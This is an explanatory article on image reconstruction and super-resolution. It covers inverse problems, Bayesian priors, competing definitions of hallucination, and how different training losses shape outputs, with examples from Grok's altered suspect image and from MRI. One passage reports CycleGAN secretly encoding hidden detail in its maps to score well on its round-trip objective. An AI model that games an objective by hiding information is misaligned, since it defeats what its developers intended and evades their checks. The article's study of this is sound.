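# Choosing training objectives that keep generated images faithful to the real scene

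## Scenes, measurements and training objectives

Image reconstruction produces a picture of a scene from incomplete data. A phone does this when it enlarges a distant bird, and a hospital scanner does it when it turns a shortened scan into a picture of a brain. Neural networks now do much of this work. Many of the newest are generative models, which learn what images tend to look like from large collections of them and can then produce new ones. Their outputs are sharp and usually plausible, but they sometimes contain things that were not in the scene.

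In one such case, in September 2025, the FBI released grainy security-camera stills of a "person of interest" after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to enhance the stills, and a Utah sheriff's office shared one of the results as a "much clearer image of the suspect". *Fact check* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, compared it with the original and found a watch and a bystander in black trousers that were not in the original, and a gibberish symbol on the cap. According to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*, Grok had produced a different person and turned the flag on the shirt into a white patch of random shapes. People online then saw that the enhanced face did not match the arrested man's mugshot and concluded that the police had the wrong man.

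The watch was not in the file that the users uploaded, so the model must have supplied it from patterns it had picked up in training. Researchers call realistic-looking content that the scene does not contain a hallucination. Some products add detail by design. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* advertises a 100× phone zoom that starts from the few shapes and colours the camera caught and "fills in the rest of the missing information". Hardly anyone will mind this in a photo of a distant deer, but it matters a great deal in a photo of a suspect. At least one police force has stopped using AI to enhance suspect photos. *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance suspect photos* (Weston, 2026) reports that the sheriff changed the policy after the office took down an AI-altered picture connected with a break-in at a speedway.

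### One measurement, many scenes

Enlarging a photograph is an example of an inverse problem. A known process has turned a scene into data, and the task is to work back from the data to the scene. In symbols:

y = A(x) + noise

Here x is the actual scene depicted, written as a list of pixel values. In a rendered video game, the scene is the content that the developers authored. The measurement y is the incomplete or noisy data that the model receives, and A is the forward model, the process that leads from x to y. Tachella and Davies (2026) apply this equation to a wide range of imaging problems in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, and three of those problems will come up repeatedly.

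In denoising, A leaves the scene unchanged, so y is the scene plus noise. In super-resolution, which means enlarging a photograph, A blurs the sharp image and then discards most of its pixels. Any picture is also a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures how strongly each pattern is present instead of recording pixels. Accelerated MRI saves time by skipping many of the patterns. Its forward model is A(x) = b · F(x), where F is the Fourier transform, which splits the picture into waves, and b is a mask with a 1 for every wave the scanner records and a 0 for every wave it skips. *User Manual for Model-based Imaging Inverse Problem* (2025) adds a map of the receiving coil's sensitivity at each point of the body as another factor.

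Shrinking a photograph cannot simply be reversed, because different originals can produce the same small photograph. The crudest way to shrink one is to replace each block of two by two pixels with its average. If a pixel in the small photograph has a brightness of 100, the original block could have been flat grey (100 in all four places), vertical stripes (200 and 0 in both rows), horizontal stripes (200 and 200 above 0 and 0) or a check (200 and 0 above 0 and 200). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Tools Making Images Look Better* describes the same problem with a real image, a fuzzy picture of someone in what seems to be a greyish shirt, which could equally well have vertical stripes, horizontal stripes or checks.

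If A is linear and A(n) = 0 for some pattern n, then A(x + n) = A(x), so no measurement made through A can distinguish scene x from scene x + n. The set of all such patterns is called the null space of A, and it can be enormous. In *Image Super-Resolution via Iterative Refinement*, Saharia, Ho and colleagues (2021) enlarged faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 128 by 128. For each colour, 256 known values had to determine 16,384 unknown ones, which leaves at least 16,128 independent directions in which the large picture can change while the small one stays the same. In accelerated MRI, the skipped waves make up the null space, since they could have any strength without changing the measurements. Denoising has no null space, but the noise still makes the scene uncertain, since a pixel measured at 103 may have been 100 or 105.

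Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) describes enlarging one low-resolution face threefold in eight separate runs, with the same software and settings each time. The results looked like eight slightly different people, varying in the eyes, eyebrows and hairline.

### Prior and posterior

Something other than the measurement has to choose among the candidates. For a long time engineers wrote that something by hand. They looked for the image x that minimised

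‖y − A(x)‖² + ρ(x)

The first term is large when the image disagrees with the measurement. The second is large for images the designer considered unlikely, such as very jagged ones. Neural networks replaced the hand-written ρ with knowledge learned from examples. For accelerated MRI, Tachella and Davies cite an improvement of 6 decibels over a standard hand-written rule in PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy. That improvement cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

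In probability, this background knowledge is called the prior, which is what the model has learned about how likely different images are without the measurement. The posterior is the probability distribution over scenes given the measurement. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each scene's prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability that the scene would have produced this measurement, and then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

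Quanta Magazine reports that Tomer Michaeli, an electrical engineer at the Technion in Israel, ran a poor photograph of a licence plate through a leading AI enhancer, which turned a 1 into something most like a 0. Michaeli's own, more open-ended algorithm found 0, 1 and 8 equally likely. The following invented numbers show how both results can come from the same smudge. Suppose a 0, a 1 or an 8 would each produce this smudge 30% of the time, no other digit ever would, and 0 is twice as common as either 1 or 8 on the plates in the model's training data.

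| Digit | Prior | Likelihood of this smudge | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 25% |
| all others | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The photograph gives no reason to prefer 0 to 1. The 0's lead comes entirely from the training plates, and with equal priors the three digits would tie at a third each. A program that prints only the most likely digit will still print a 0 as crisp as if the photograph had clearly shown one. A better photograph changes the result. If a 1 would still produce it 30% of the time, but a 0 or an 8 only 1% of the time, the products become 0.002 for the 0, 0.03 for the 1 and 0.001 for the 8, and the probability of a 1 rises to about 91% despite its lower prior. The prior therefore matters most when the measurement is weakest, which is also when people most want an enhancer.

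The old formula turns out to be Bayes' rule in disguise. *Deep generative priors for 3D brain analysis* (2025) writes the rule in logarithms:

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + constant

For the usual Gaussian noise, the negative log-likelihood is, up to scaling, the squared disagreement with the measurement, and ρ(x) takes the place of the negative log-prior. According to the paper, hand-written priors that favor smooth or sparse images contain very little information about what a brain looks like. A learned prior can contain much more, including a good deal that is true of most brains but false of the one being scanned.

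### What training rewards

A network learns its prior, like the rest of its behaviour, from training. It starts as a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The training objective is a single quantity computed from the network's outputs, which training either minimises (a loss) or maximises (a reward). In the standard set-up, developers collect sharp images x, make a measurement y from each, and use the average squared difference between the network's output and x as the loss. These pairs are easy to make for super-resolution, because developers can simply shrink good photographs. For scans, the true image is often hard to obtain, and Tachella and Davies point out that this kind of training suits problems that someone has, in a sense, already solved.

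Training then moves the weights against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For example, a toy network with a single weight w outputs w times y. If y is 2, the true value is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from w gives w = 2.6, an output of 5.2 and a loss of 0.64. Real training repeats this step many times, for all the weights at once, on small random batches of images.

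Only the objective guides training. If two sets of weights have the same loss, training does not favor the one the developers would prefer, because anything they wanted but left out of the objective has no effect on the gradient.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) describe a model that exploited a gap between its training objective and the intended result. They trained two networks together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, one to turn photographs into maps and the other to turn maps back into photographs. The objective rewarded maps that looked real and round trips that returned the original photograph. This was meant to make the map show what was really on the ground. But a map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs fit any one map, and a round trip that relied only on the map's visible content could not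 be exact. The trained model's round trip was nearly exact anyway. It perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

The first network encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal that people would not notice. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, the reconstruction failed, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it too. They describe the model as having learned to "cheat", but hiding the detail was consistent with the objective, which rewarded a recoverable photograph rather than the correspondence between places and maps that the model's makers wanted.

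### Three ways to produce an image

A regression network is the simplest design. It produces one picture from each measurement, and the same measurement always gives the same picture. Some versions also use the forward model. They adjust a draft picture to agree better with y, clean it up with a small network, and repeat these steps for a fixed number of rounds. Many contest entries in super-resolution still use regression networks as their backbone. For the grey shirt, though, such a network can produce only one output, which depends on the loss used in training.

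A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator produces an image in one pass from the measurement and, often, some random numbers. The discriminator takes both real images and the generator's images, and scores how real each one looks. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to separate the two kinds better and adjusting the generator's weights to raise the score of its own images. After training, the developers keep only the generator. GAN training is hard to keep stable, and Saharia and colleagues note that GANs for super-resolution often need an extra loss to keep the output consistent with the small photograph.

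A diffusion model builds its picture gradually. In training, the developers take a sharp image x and mix it with random noise ε:

noisy image = √γ · x + √(1 − γ) · ε

The image is almost clean when γ is near 1 and almost pure static when γ is near 0. The network learns to estimate the noise at every level in between. To enlarge a photograph, the model of Saharia and colleagues starts from pure static, guided by a smoothly stretched copy of the small photograph. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise. This produces a sharp picture after at most 100 steps. Different static leads to a different picture, so the model can produce many candidates, while a regression network produces one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as turning noise into data by reversing the stages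 that turned data into noise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion as the basis of the best current generators of images, audio and video. Faster variants exist, and Google's phone zoom needs a single step.

The results can be very convincing. Saharia and colleagues showed people a tiny face together with two large ones, the true photograph and the model's version, and asked them to choose between the large ones. For faces enlarged eightfold, people picked the model's version close to half the time, about as often as they would by guessing. They picked the version from the best GAN in the comparison 34% of the time. But people could compare the large faces only with the tiny one, which many different faces would fit, so they could pick the model's version even if it showed a different person.

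Contest results give further evidence that accuracy and visual quality can diverge. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 31 teams on their enlargements of the same 100 photographs, once by pixel accuracy and once by a combination of automatic scores for visual quality. The team in second place for visual quality came 25th for accuracy, and the team in fifth place came last. Samsung's camera team won both rankings, though the placings alone do not show whether it did so with the same images. Most teams had evidently built for one ranking or the other. Either kind of success may do for a holiday photo, but a radiologist or a detective needs to know which training objectives keep an image faithful to the real scene and which only make it look plausible.

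## What it means for an output to be faithful

An output is faithful if it matches the particular scene in front of the camera or scanner, and plausible if it matches what such scenes usually look like. The watch that Grok added to the FBI's still was plausible, since many men wear watches, but it was not faithful. An output can also be faithful but implausible. Some people have six fingers on one hand, and a faithful picture of such a hand looks like a typical AI mistake.

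Faithfulness is hard to check because people who need an enhanced image rarely have the true one to compare it with. Researchers therefore tend to report low distortion, realism or consistency with the measurement instead. These are useful, but an output can have any of them without being faithful.

### Four properties that come apart

Distortion is the distance between an output x̂ and the true image x of the same scene. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) writes the average distortion as E[Δ(x, x̂)], where Δ is a measure of difference that is never negative and equals zero when x̂ = x. The most common choice of Δ is the mean squared error over the pixels.

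Realism has nothing to do with any one scene. Blau and Michaeli define it through the distance between two distributions, p(real) for real images and p(output) for the model's outputs, and they tie it to a simple test. A judge sees one image, equally likely to be real or to come from the model, and has to decide which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability

½ + ½ · TV(p(real), p(output))

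where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At 0, the judge might as well toss a coin.

An output x̂ has measurement consistency if passing it through the forward model A gives back the measurement y, up to noise. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) states this as the condition that A(x̂) − y is no larger than the noise could be. The paper defines the feasible set of y as all realistic scenes that could have produced y.

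The striped shirt makes a good test. Suppose that every shirt in the world has regular stripes, and that a two-by-two block of this one has vertical stripes, with brightness 200, 0 in both rows. The small photograph records only the average, 100, give or take a few levels of noise. Here are six possible outputs:

| Output | Top row / bottom row | Mean squared error | Consistent with 100? | Realistic? | Right stripe direction? |
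|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 100, 100 / 100, 100 | 10,000 | yes | no | no |
| Horizontal stripes | 200, 200 / 0, 0 | 20,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel off | 0, 200 / 0, 200 | 40,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Vertical stripes, too bright | 220, 20 / 220, 20 | 400 | no | yes | yes |
| Vertical stripes with a smudge | 200, 0 / 160, 40 | 800 | yes | no | yes |
| Some other shirt | 180, 180 / 60, 60 | 14,000 | no | yes | no |

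Plain grey has a quarter of the squared error of the shifted vertical stripes, but anyone who wants to know which way the stripes run would choose the shifted ones. A forensic examiner matching the shirt to a torn scrap might need the stripes' exact position and reject both. The horizontal stripes are worrying because they look right and agree with the measurement, so nobody could tell that they run the wrong way without access to the shirt. The smudged stripes still show the correct direction, even though they look wrong.

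Distortion is an average over all the pixels, so it can also be very low when something important in a large image is wrong. Suppose a model adds a false spot, 10 pixels by 10 and 100 levels too bright, to an otherwise perfect scan of 512 by 512 pixels. The mean squared error is 100 × 100² / 512², or about 3.8. Brightening the whole scan by 2 levels, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a slightly higher error of 4. Kc, Zeng and colleagues, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warn in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) that scores for the whole image do not reflect whether deep learning methods preserve small features such as lesions.

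Blau and Michaeli illustrate the gap between realism and faithfulness with an extreme case, a program that ignores its input and returns a real photograph drawn at random. Its outputs have exactly the distribution of real photographs, so its realism is perfect, and even the best judge does no better than chance at telling the two apart. Yet someone who uploads a blurred licence plate may get back a photograph of a beach. No judge, however good, can catch this error, because the test shows the judge the output without the input.

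A consistency check would reject the beach image, because it does not shrink to the blurred licence plate. But even if a program outputs only real photographs that shrink to the right small picture, its outputs can still be wrong. Iagaru and colleagues give an example of a network that enlarges handwritten digits and was trained without any 1s, 3s or 4s. Given a small 4, it produced a sharp 9 that, when shrunk, matched the input to within the noise. They then shrank the false 9 and made fifty copies with different noise added. The network kept producing a 9, so the stability of its output did not reveal the error either.

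*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) measures the same gap between matching the measurement and matching the true image, using brain scans. Its test images are made by steering a diffusion model away from the true image in chosen patches while keeping it consistent with the measurement. In those patches, the mismatch with the measurement was 0.003, compared with 0.006 for an ordinary reconstruction, but the image error was 0.041, compared with 0.022. Without the true image, a hospital could check only the mismatch with the measurement, and would therefore rate the false patches as better than the ordinary reconstruction.

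### Blaming the prior

Researchers do not agree on which errors count as hallucinations. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) reviews the conflicting definitions in medical imaging. They differ on whether removed content counts or only added content, and on whether the false content must look realistic or can include dreamlike shapes. Researchers also disagree about whether traditional, non-AI methods can hallucinate.

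Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, proposed a formal definition based on where the error comes from. They reserve the word for false structures that the prior put there. For a linear forward model A, they split every image into two parts:

x = A⁺A x + (I − A⁺A) x

Here I is the operator that leaves an image unchanged, and A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which turns a measurement back into an image without adding anything the measurement lacks. For the shirt, A⁺ copies the average into all four pixels, and for accelerated MRI it sets the skipped waves to zero. The first term is the measured part of the image, and the second is the null part, which lies in the null space. In practice, Bhadra and colleagues also move patterns into the null part if A records them too weakly to distinguish from noise.

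Each part has its own hallucination map. The map for the measured part is the output's measured part minus A⁺y, so anyone with the measurement and the forward model can compute it. The map for the null part is the output's null part minus the true image's null part, so computing it requires the true image. It includes only the pixels where the output's null part is not zero.

The true shirt has a null part of +100, −100 / +100, −100. The horizontal stripes have a null part of +100, +100 / −100, −100, which gives the map 0, +200 / −200, 0. Plain grey has a null part of zero, so it counts as free of hallucination although it is wrong at every pixel. Bhadra and colleagues intend this result, because plain grey contains no guess to attribute to the prior.

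However, under this rule a small improvement can sharply increase the measured hallucination. The output 101, 99 / 101, 99 is one level closer to the true stripes than plain grey is. But its null part is no longer zero, so every pixel now counts, and the map jumps from 0 to 99 levels at each of them, nearly as much as the whole stripe pattern.

In a simulated MRI experiment that kept a third of the data, two methods that do not learn from training images smoothed away fine structures in the brain, and hallucination maps marked those places as hallucinated. A network trained on 2,500 adult brain images preserved the structures better, but it did about as badly as the other two methods on children's scans from another dataset. All three methods also produced a false structure that the hallucination maps did not mark. It came from errors in the simulated measurement, so under this definition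 it was an ordinary artefact.

### Who could notice

Kim and colleagues classify hallucinations more by the evidence against the output than by their cause. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the measurement, so that A(x̂) ≠ A(x), and extrinsic if A(x̂) = A(x) but the content is still wrong. (Their formula for the extrinsic case also requires A⁻¹ to give different results for A(x̂) and A(x), which is impossible when the two are equal, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) This distinction also works for nonlinear forward models, unlike the split by Bhadra and colleagues. A consistency check can expose an intrinsic hallucination that is large enough to stand out from the noise. Detecting an extrinsic one requires the true image or outside knowledge, such as how many kidneys people have.

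*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) defines content as hallucinated if it meets three conditions: the reconstruction procedure introduced or substantially amplified it, it looks like meaningful content rather than random noise, and it is not faithful to the true image "in a way justified by the measurement model". Type I hallucinations are visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the output alone. Type II hallucinations look reasonable but are wrong, like the piece of eyeglass frame that a standard diffusion method added to a face while removing blur.

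Type I and Type II hallucinations do not correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An extra finger may be so thin that it vanishes when the picture shrinks, so a consistency check would miss it even though any viewer would see it. If a model gives someone brown hair when the small photograph clearly shows blond, the check finds the error, but a viewer who sees only the output has no reason to suspect it. Looking at the output and checking it against the measurement can therefore catch different errors, and the dangerous hallucinations are those that get past both.

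*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" only for realistic-looking details that do not exist in the true image, which excludes most of Type I. This narrower sense is more useful for choosing a training objective, because viewers can see for themselves that something is wrong with a garbled hand. Realistic errors can be much harder to notice. In a medical example from Kc and colleagues, a GAN enlarged a computed tomography (CT) image fourfold, turning one continuous loop of bowel into two and producing a plaque-like spot elsewhere. The result looks like real anatomy, and the errors become clear only through careful comparison with the full-resolution scan.

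### Hard cases

Researchers disagree about whether a model that removes a tumour from an image has hallucinated. Kc and colleagues call this a "subtractive" hallucination. Xia and colleagues recommend a narrower definition for nuclear medicine, limited to false abnormalities and artefacts that look real, and they class an omitted lesion as a general error. This distinction is hard to maintain because an image has to show something at every pixel, so a model that removes a tumour replaces it with realistic healthy tissue that the patient does not have. The omission may well be worse for the patient than a false abnormality.

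Jin and colleagues write that blurring and missing texture are "not necessarily hallucinations", which fits the ordinary use of the word. A blurred number plate is hard to read, but it does not lead anyone to the wrong car. *VHA* (2026), on enlarging photographs, is stricter and counts any loss of what the true image shows as hallucination. There is a case for this when the blur is local, because if a model smooths out a small lesion and keeps the tissue around it sharp, the viewer has no sign that anything is missing.

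The definitions differ more sharply when a model enlarges a photo of a football pitch and makes up every blade of grass. *VHA* counts added content that the true image does not support. One of its examples is a knitted fabric whose texture the model changed, so the grass would presumably count too. *Hallucination Score* (2025) accepts new texture that a human observer would not notice as out of place, but counts as errors any added detail that alters the meaning of the scene and any faces or text that come out wrong. The null-part map of Bhadra and colleagues includes every misplaced blade. They recognise that this may be far too much, and suggest filtering the map to keep only structures that matter for a given task.

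The licence plate from the earlier example is a harder case because the output may be right. Suppose the program prints a 0 only because of the plates it was trained on, and the plate really has a 0. The output matches the scene, so it contains no hallucination by any definition that compares it with the truth. But with the example's invented numbers, the same program would be wrong about half of all such smudges.

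Jin and colleagues do not quite settle this. Their formal definition requires the content to be unfaithful, which excludes the lucky 0, but elsewhere they describe the problem as details that the measurement does not support, which would include it. It seems best to separate faithfulness from support. Faithfulness is agreement with the scene, and an output can have it by luck. Support is how far the measurement favours this content over the alternatives. A detective needs support as well, because no one looking at the 0 can tell whether the guess was lucky. One good output is therefore weak evidence about a model, and a fair test needs many scenes, including some where the common answer is wrong.

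### Whether the boundary depends on use

Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination a "fuzzy concept" and argue that no sharp, general boundary separates it from valid reconstruction, because the boundary depends on what an application can accept. A feature that is not strictly consistent with the data may ruin a quantitative analysis but still help with a diagnosis. Their formal definition covers false details that a method carries over into an image. It includes a size threshold, and they leave it to experts to find a suitable range. Experts may not agree, however. When Kim and colleagues had two experts mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.60 that the paper gives as the usual minimum.

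Regulators have good reason to want a firmer definition, since they must compare devices that do very different jobs. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, offers a "practical and universal definition". It defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which is impactful if it harms the device's performance at its task and benign otherwise. It emphasises plausibility because a device that makes fewer serious errors than its predecessor could still harm more patients if its errors are believable enough that clinicians miss them.

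The wording is universal, but Granstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for plausibility probably varies with the observer and the task. An error that fools a patient may be obvious to a doctor. Impact also varies, since the same distortion can be harmless in one part of a scan and cause a misdiagnosis in another. A benign hallucination can even become impactful years later if someone consults the old scan for a new purpose.

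*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure hallucination without an observer to judge what looks real. It surrounds each output with a region of similar images, large enough to contain the true image with a probability of at least 1 − α. The hallucination level is the average distance from the true image to that region, and the distance is zero when the true image lies inside. In the implemented version, the regions are intervals around measures of texture, and a set of known examples fixes their width. With enough examples, the truth falls outside its interval in a share of cases close to α for any network, good or bad, because a poor network gets wider intervals. The score can therefore show how far the truth falls outside the intervals, but hardly how often. Someone still has to choose α and the measure of texture.

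It is reasonable to want part of the definition to be independent of how the image will be used. The direction of the stripes on the shirt is a fact, and so is any difference between the shirt and the output. How much the measurement supports a detail can also be worked out without knowing the image's purpose, at least once the prior is fixed. But which differences matter depends on the use, and none of these definitions removes the need to choose them. Developers have to make that choice when they train the model. The maker of a phone zoom cannot know whether a customer will photograph a deer or a suspect, yet has to decide in advance how heavily to penalise an invented detail.

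## Objectives that reward closeness to the true image

The most common training objectives measure the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the true image, averaged over all the training pairs. The loss is zero only when every output matches its true image. However, the network receives only the measurement, and no single output can be close to every scene that fits it. Training therefore produces a compromise among those scenes, which depends on the loss used.

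### Mean, median and most probable value

*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with several unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The single number closest to all the readings is their average if closeness means squared difference, and their median if it means absolute difference. For each measurement, a network must likewise produce the single image closest to all the possible scenes.

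For squared error, take one pixel, an output a and the posterior mean m. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, splits the expected loss into two terms:

E[(a − x)² | y] = (a − m)² + Var(x | y)

The variance does not depend on a, so the best output is a = m. The squared error of an image is a sum over its pixels, so the best image has the posterior mean at every pixel.

The expected absolute error, |a − x|, is lowest when the output a is the median of the posterior. Raising a slightly increases the error for every scene in which the pixel is darker than a and reduces it by the same amount for every scene in which the pixel is brighter. Raising a therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the posterior probability lies above a.

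The 0-1 loss is 0 if the output is exactly right and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − p(a | y), so the best output is the most probable scene given y, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the difference with a pixel that can only be −1, 0 or 1, measured with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Suppose the three values have prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the measurement is y = 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives:

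| True value | Prior | Likelihood (up to a constant) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.172 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.191 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.313 | 0.46 |

The mean is 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21. The median is 0, because the running total passes one half there, and the most probable value is 1. Each of these outputs is the best under one loss:

| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
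|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (mean) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 0 (median) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 72% |
| 1 (most probable) | 1.30 | 0.79 | 54% |

No scene can have a pixel of 0.21, so the output with the lowest squared error is certain to be wrong. The most probable value has almost twice the squared error, mainly because the true value is −1 a quarter of the time, which gives a squared error of 4.

The most probable value is never 0, whatever the measurement y. For 0 to be more probable than 1, 0.2 · exp(−y²/2) must exceed 0.4 · exp(−(y − 1)²/2), which simplifies to y < ½ − ln 2, or about −0.19. By symmetry, 0 is more probable than −1 only if y is above 0.19. No measurement meets both conditions, so a program that minimises the 0-1 loss is wrong on every pixel whose true value is 0, which is a fifth of all pixels. The same happens whenever −1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0.

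### Blur as a sign of uncertainty

The same averaging blurs photographs. Suppose the small photograph of the striped shirt could have come from four equally likely patterns, with vertical or horizontal stripes in either of two positions. Every pixel is 200 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the posterior mean is plain grey. Averaging also softens edges. If a jump from 0 to 200 is equally likely to fall at any of four neighbouring positions, the average rises gradually through 50, 100 and 150, even though the edge is sharp in every candidate image.

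This kind of blur is informative because the posterior mean is crisp where the possible scenes agree and soft where they differ. If one position of the vertical stripes had a probability of 40% and the other three patterns 20% each, the mean would be 120, 80 / 120, 80, with faint stripes because the evidence for them is weak. The median would be 200, 0 / 200, 0, which shows the stripes at full contrast even though they are more likely wrong than right. On this reading, Jin and colleagues are right not to treat blur in itself as hallucination. But a viewer still cannot tell whether grey means unknown stripes or a plain grey shirt.

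Taking medians pixel by pixel can also produce an image that matches none of the candidates. Suppose three 2×2 patterns are equally likely: [200, 0 / 200, 0], [200, 200 / 0, 0] and [200, 0 / 0, 200], where the slash separates rows. The top left pixel is bright in all three, but each other pixel is bright in only one, so the output is [200, 0 / 0, 0]. Its average brightness is 50, although the measurement and all three patterns average 100.

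Lehtinen and colleagues confirmed these differences by training networks on pairs of damaged copies of the same photograph. In one test they covered the copies with random text. Each pixel kept its original colour more often than not, so the median was the original colour, and a network trained with absolute error removed the text. Squared error left a tint of the average text colour. In another test they replaced pixels with random colours. Absolute error worked well until about half the pixels were wrong, whereas a loss that approximates the 0-1 loss showed little bias even at 90%, because the true colour was still the most common. They needed an approximation because the exact 0-1 loss equals 1 for almost every output and so provides no gradient for training.

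The choice between squared and absolute error makes much less difference in ordinary denoising. *Noise2Noise Revisited* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean and median coincide when the posterior is symmetric, and nearly coincide when it is narrow compared with the noise. In its tests on artificial noise, absolute error was better by less than 1 decibel. The striped shirt is a harder case because its possible scenes differ greatly from one another.

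### The most probable image can be blank

The MAP estimate never averages, so it may avoid blur, but it can lose the content of the original image. The old hand-written formula computes this estimate if ρ(x) is the negative log-prior. Blau and Michaeli tested it on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, drawn from a collection of 54,000 different digit images and 5,400 identical blank squares. A blank square had a prior probability of 1 in 11, and each digit image 1 in 59,400. The program therefore chose a digit image over the blank only when the noisy picture was more than 5,400 times as likely to arise from that digit image as from the blank. As the noise increased, blanks came to dominate the output, although ten out of eleven originals contained a digit.

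Something similar happens with photographs. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, depending on the noise level, even though the training data contained no cartoons. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it almost never occurs because there are so many mixed sequences. Detailed photographs are likewise improbable individually, but together they make up nearly everything a camera records. *A Morse-Bott Framework for Blind Inverse Problems* (2025) shows how this affects the removal of an unknown blur. The model assigns blurry photographs a higher probability than sharp ones, so the overall MAP solution is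 to leave the photograph blurred.

### Why no distance reproduces real images

For a fixed problem, some distances can give outputs with the same distribution as real images, but the match may not hold when the noise changes. If the three-valued pixel were never 0, the most probable value would be −1 half the time and 1 half the time, as the true pixel is. With the original priors, even absolute error comes close. Its output is 0 in about 22% of cases, and the true pixel is 0 in 20%. But if the standard deviation of the noise doubles, the output is 0 in about 39% of cases, even though the scenes haven't changed.

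Blau and Michaeli call a distance "stably distribution preserving" if minimising it still reproduces the real distribution after any small change in the joint distribution of scenes and measurements. Their Theorem 1 states that no distance has this property if the measurement leaves the scene uncertain and only one rule for choosing outputs minimises the distance.

The proof uses the fact that the best output for a measurement depends only on the posterior, not on how often that measurement occurs. Suppose the outputs match the distribution of real images however common each measurement is. Then they must match it for each measurement separately, so the program must draw its output at random from the posterior. But a program that minimises an average distance can choose at random only among outputs that tie for the lowest expected distance, so all the scenes it draws from would have to tie.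 It could then leave some of them out and do equally well, which contradicts the assumption that there is a single best rule.

Theorem 2 covers the case where several rules tie for the lowest average distance. At least one of them then produces the wrong distribution, so minimising the distance cannot guarantee the right one. Closeness losses may still be useful for faithfulness, which concerns one scene rather than a whole distribution, but the two theorems show that they cannot be relied on to produce realism as well.

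### Comparing features instead of pixels

Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei, in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016), proposed a different kind of closeness. They passed the output and the true image through VGG, an existing network for recognising objects in photographs, and compared its internal responses to the two. If ψ(x) is the list of responses in one layer, the loss is, up to scaling,

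‖ψ(x̂) − ψ(x)‖²

Suppose a feature ψ is the absolute difference in brightness between the left and right columns of the shirt, and the stripes are certainly vertical but could be in either position. Plain grey has ψ = 0, while both possible shirts have ψ = 200, so the feature loss penalises grey and gives a perfect score to crisp stripes in either position. If the stripes might equally well be horizontal, ψ is 200 or 0 with equal probability. The loss still averages over the possible scenes, but it averages their features, so the best compromise is ψ = 100, which half-strength vertical stripes (150, 50 / 150, 50) achieve.

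Ties like the one between the two positions also occur with real networks. Blau and Michaeli note that the first few layers of a network like VGG often discard information, so different images can have identical features, and their Theorem 2 applies in that case.

Ledig, Theis and colleagues measured the effect in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016). They trained the same enlarging network once with squared error and once with VGG features (plus a small smoothness penalty), and asked 26 people to rate the results from 1 to 5. On a standard set of 14 images, the feature loss lowered PSNR from 28.5 to 27.2 decibels, or about a third more squared error. The average rating rose only from 2.98 to 3.15.

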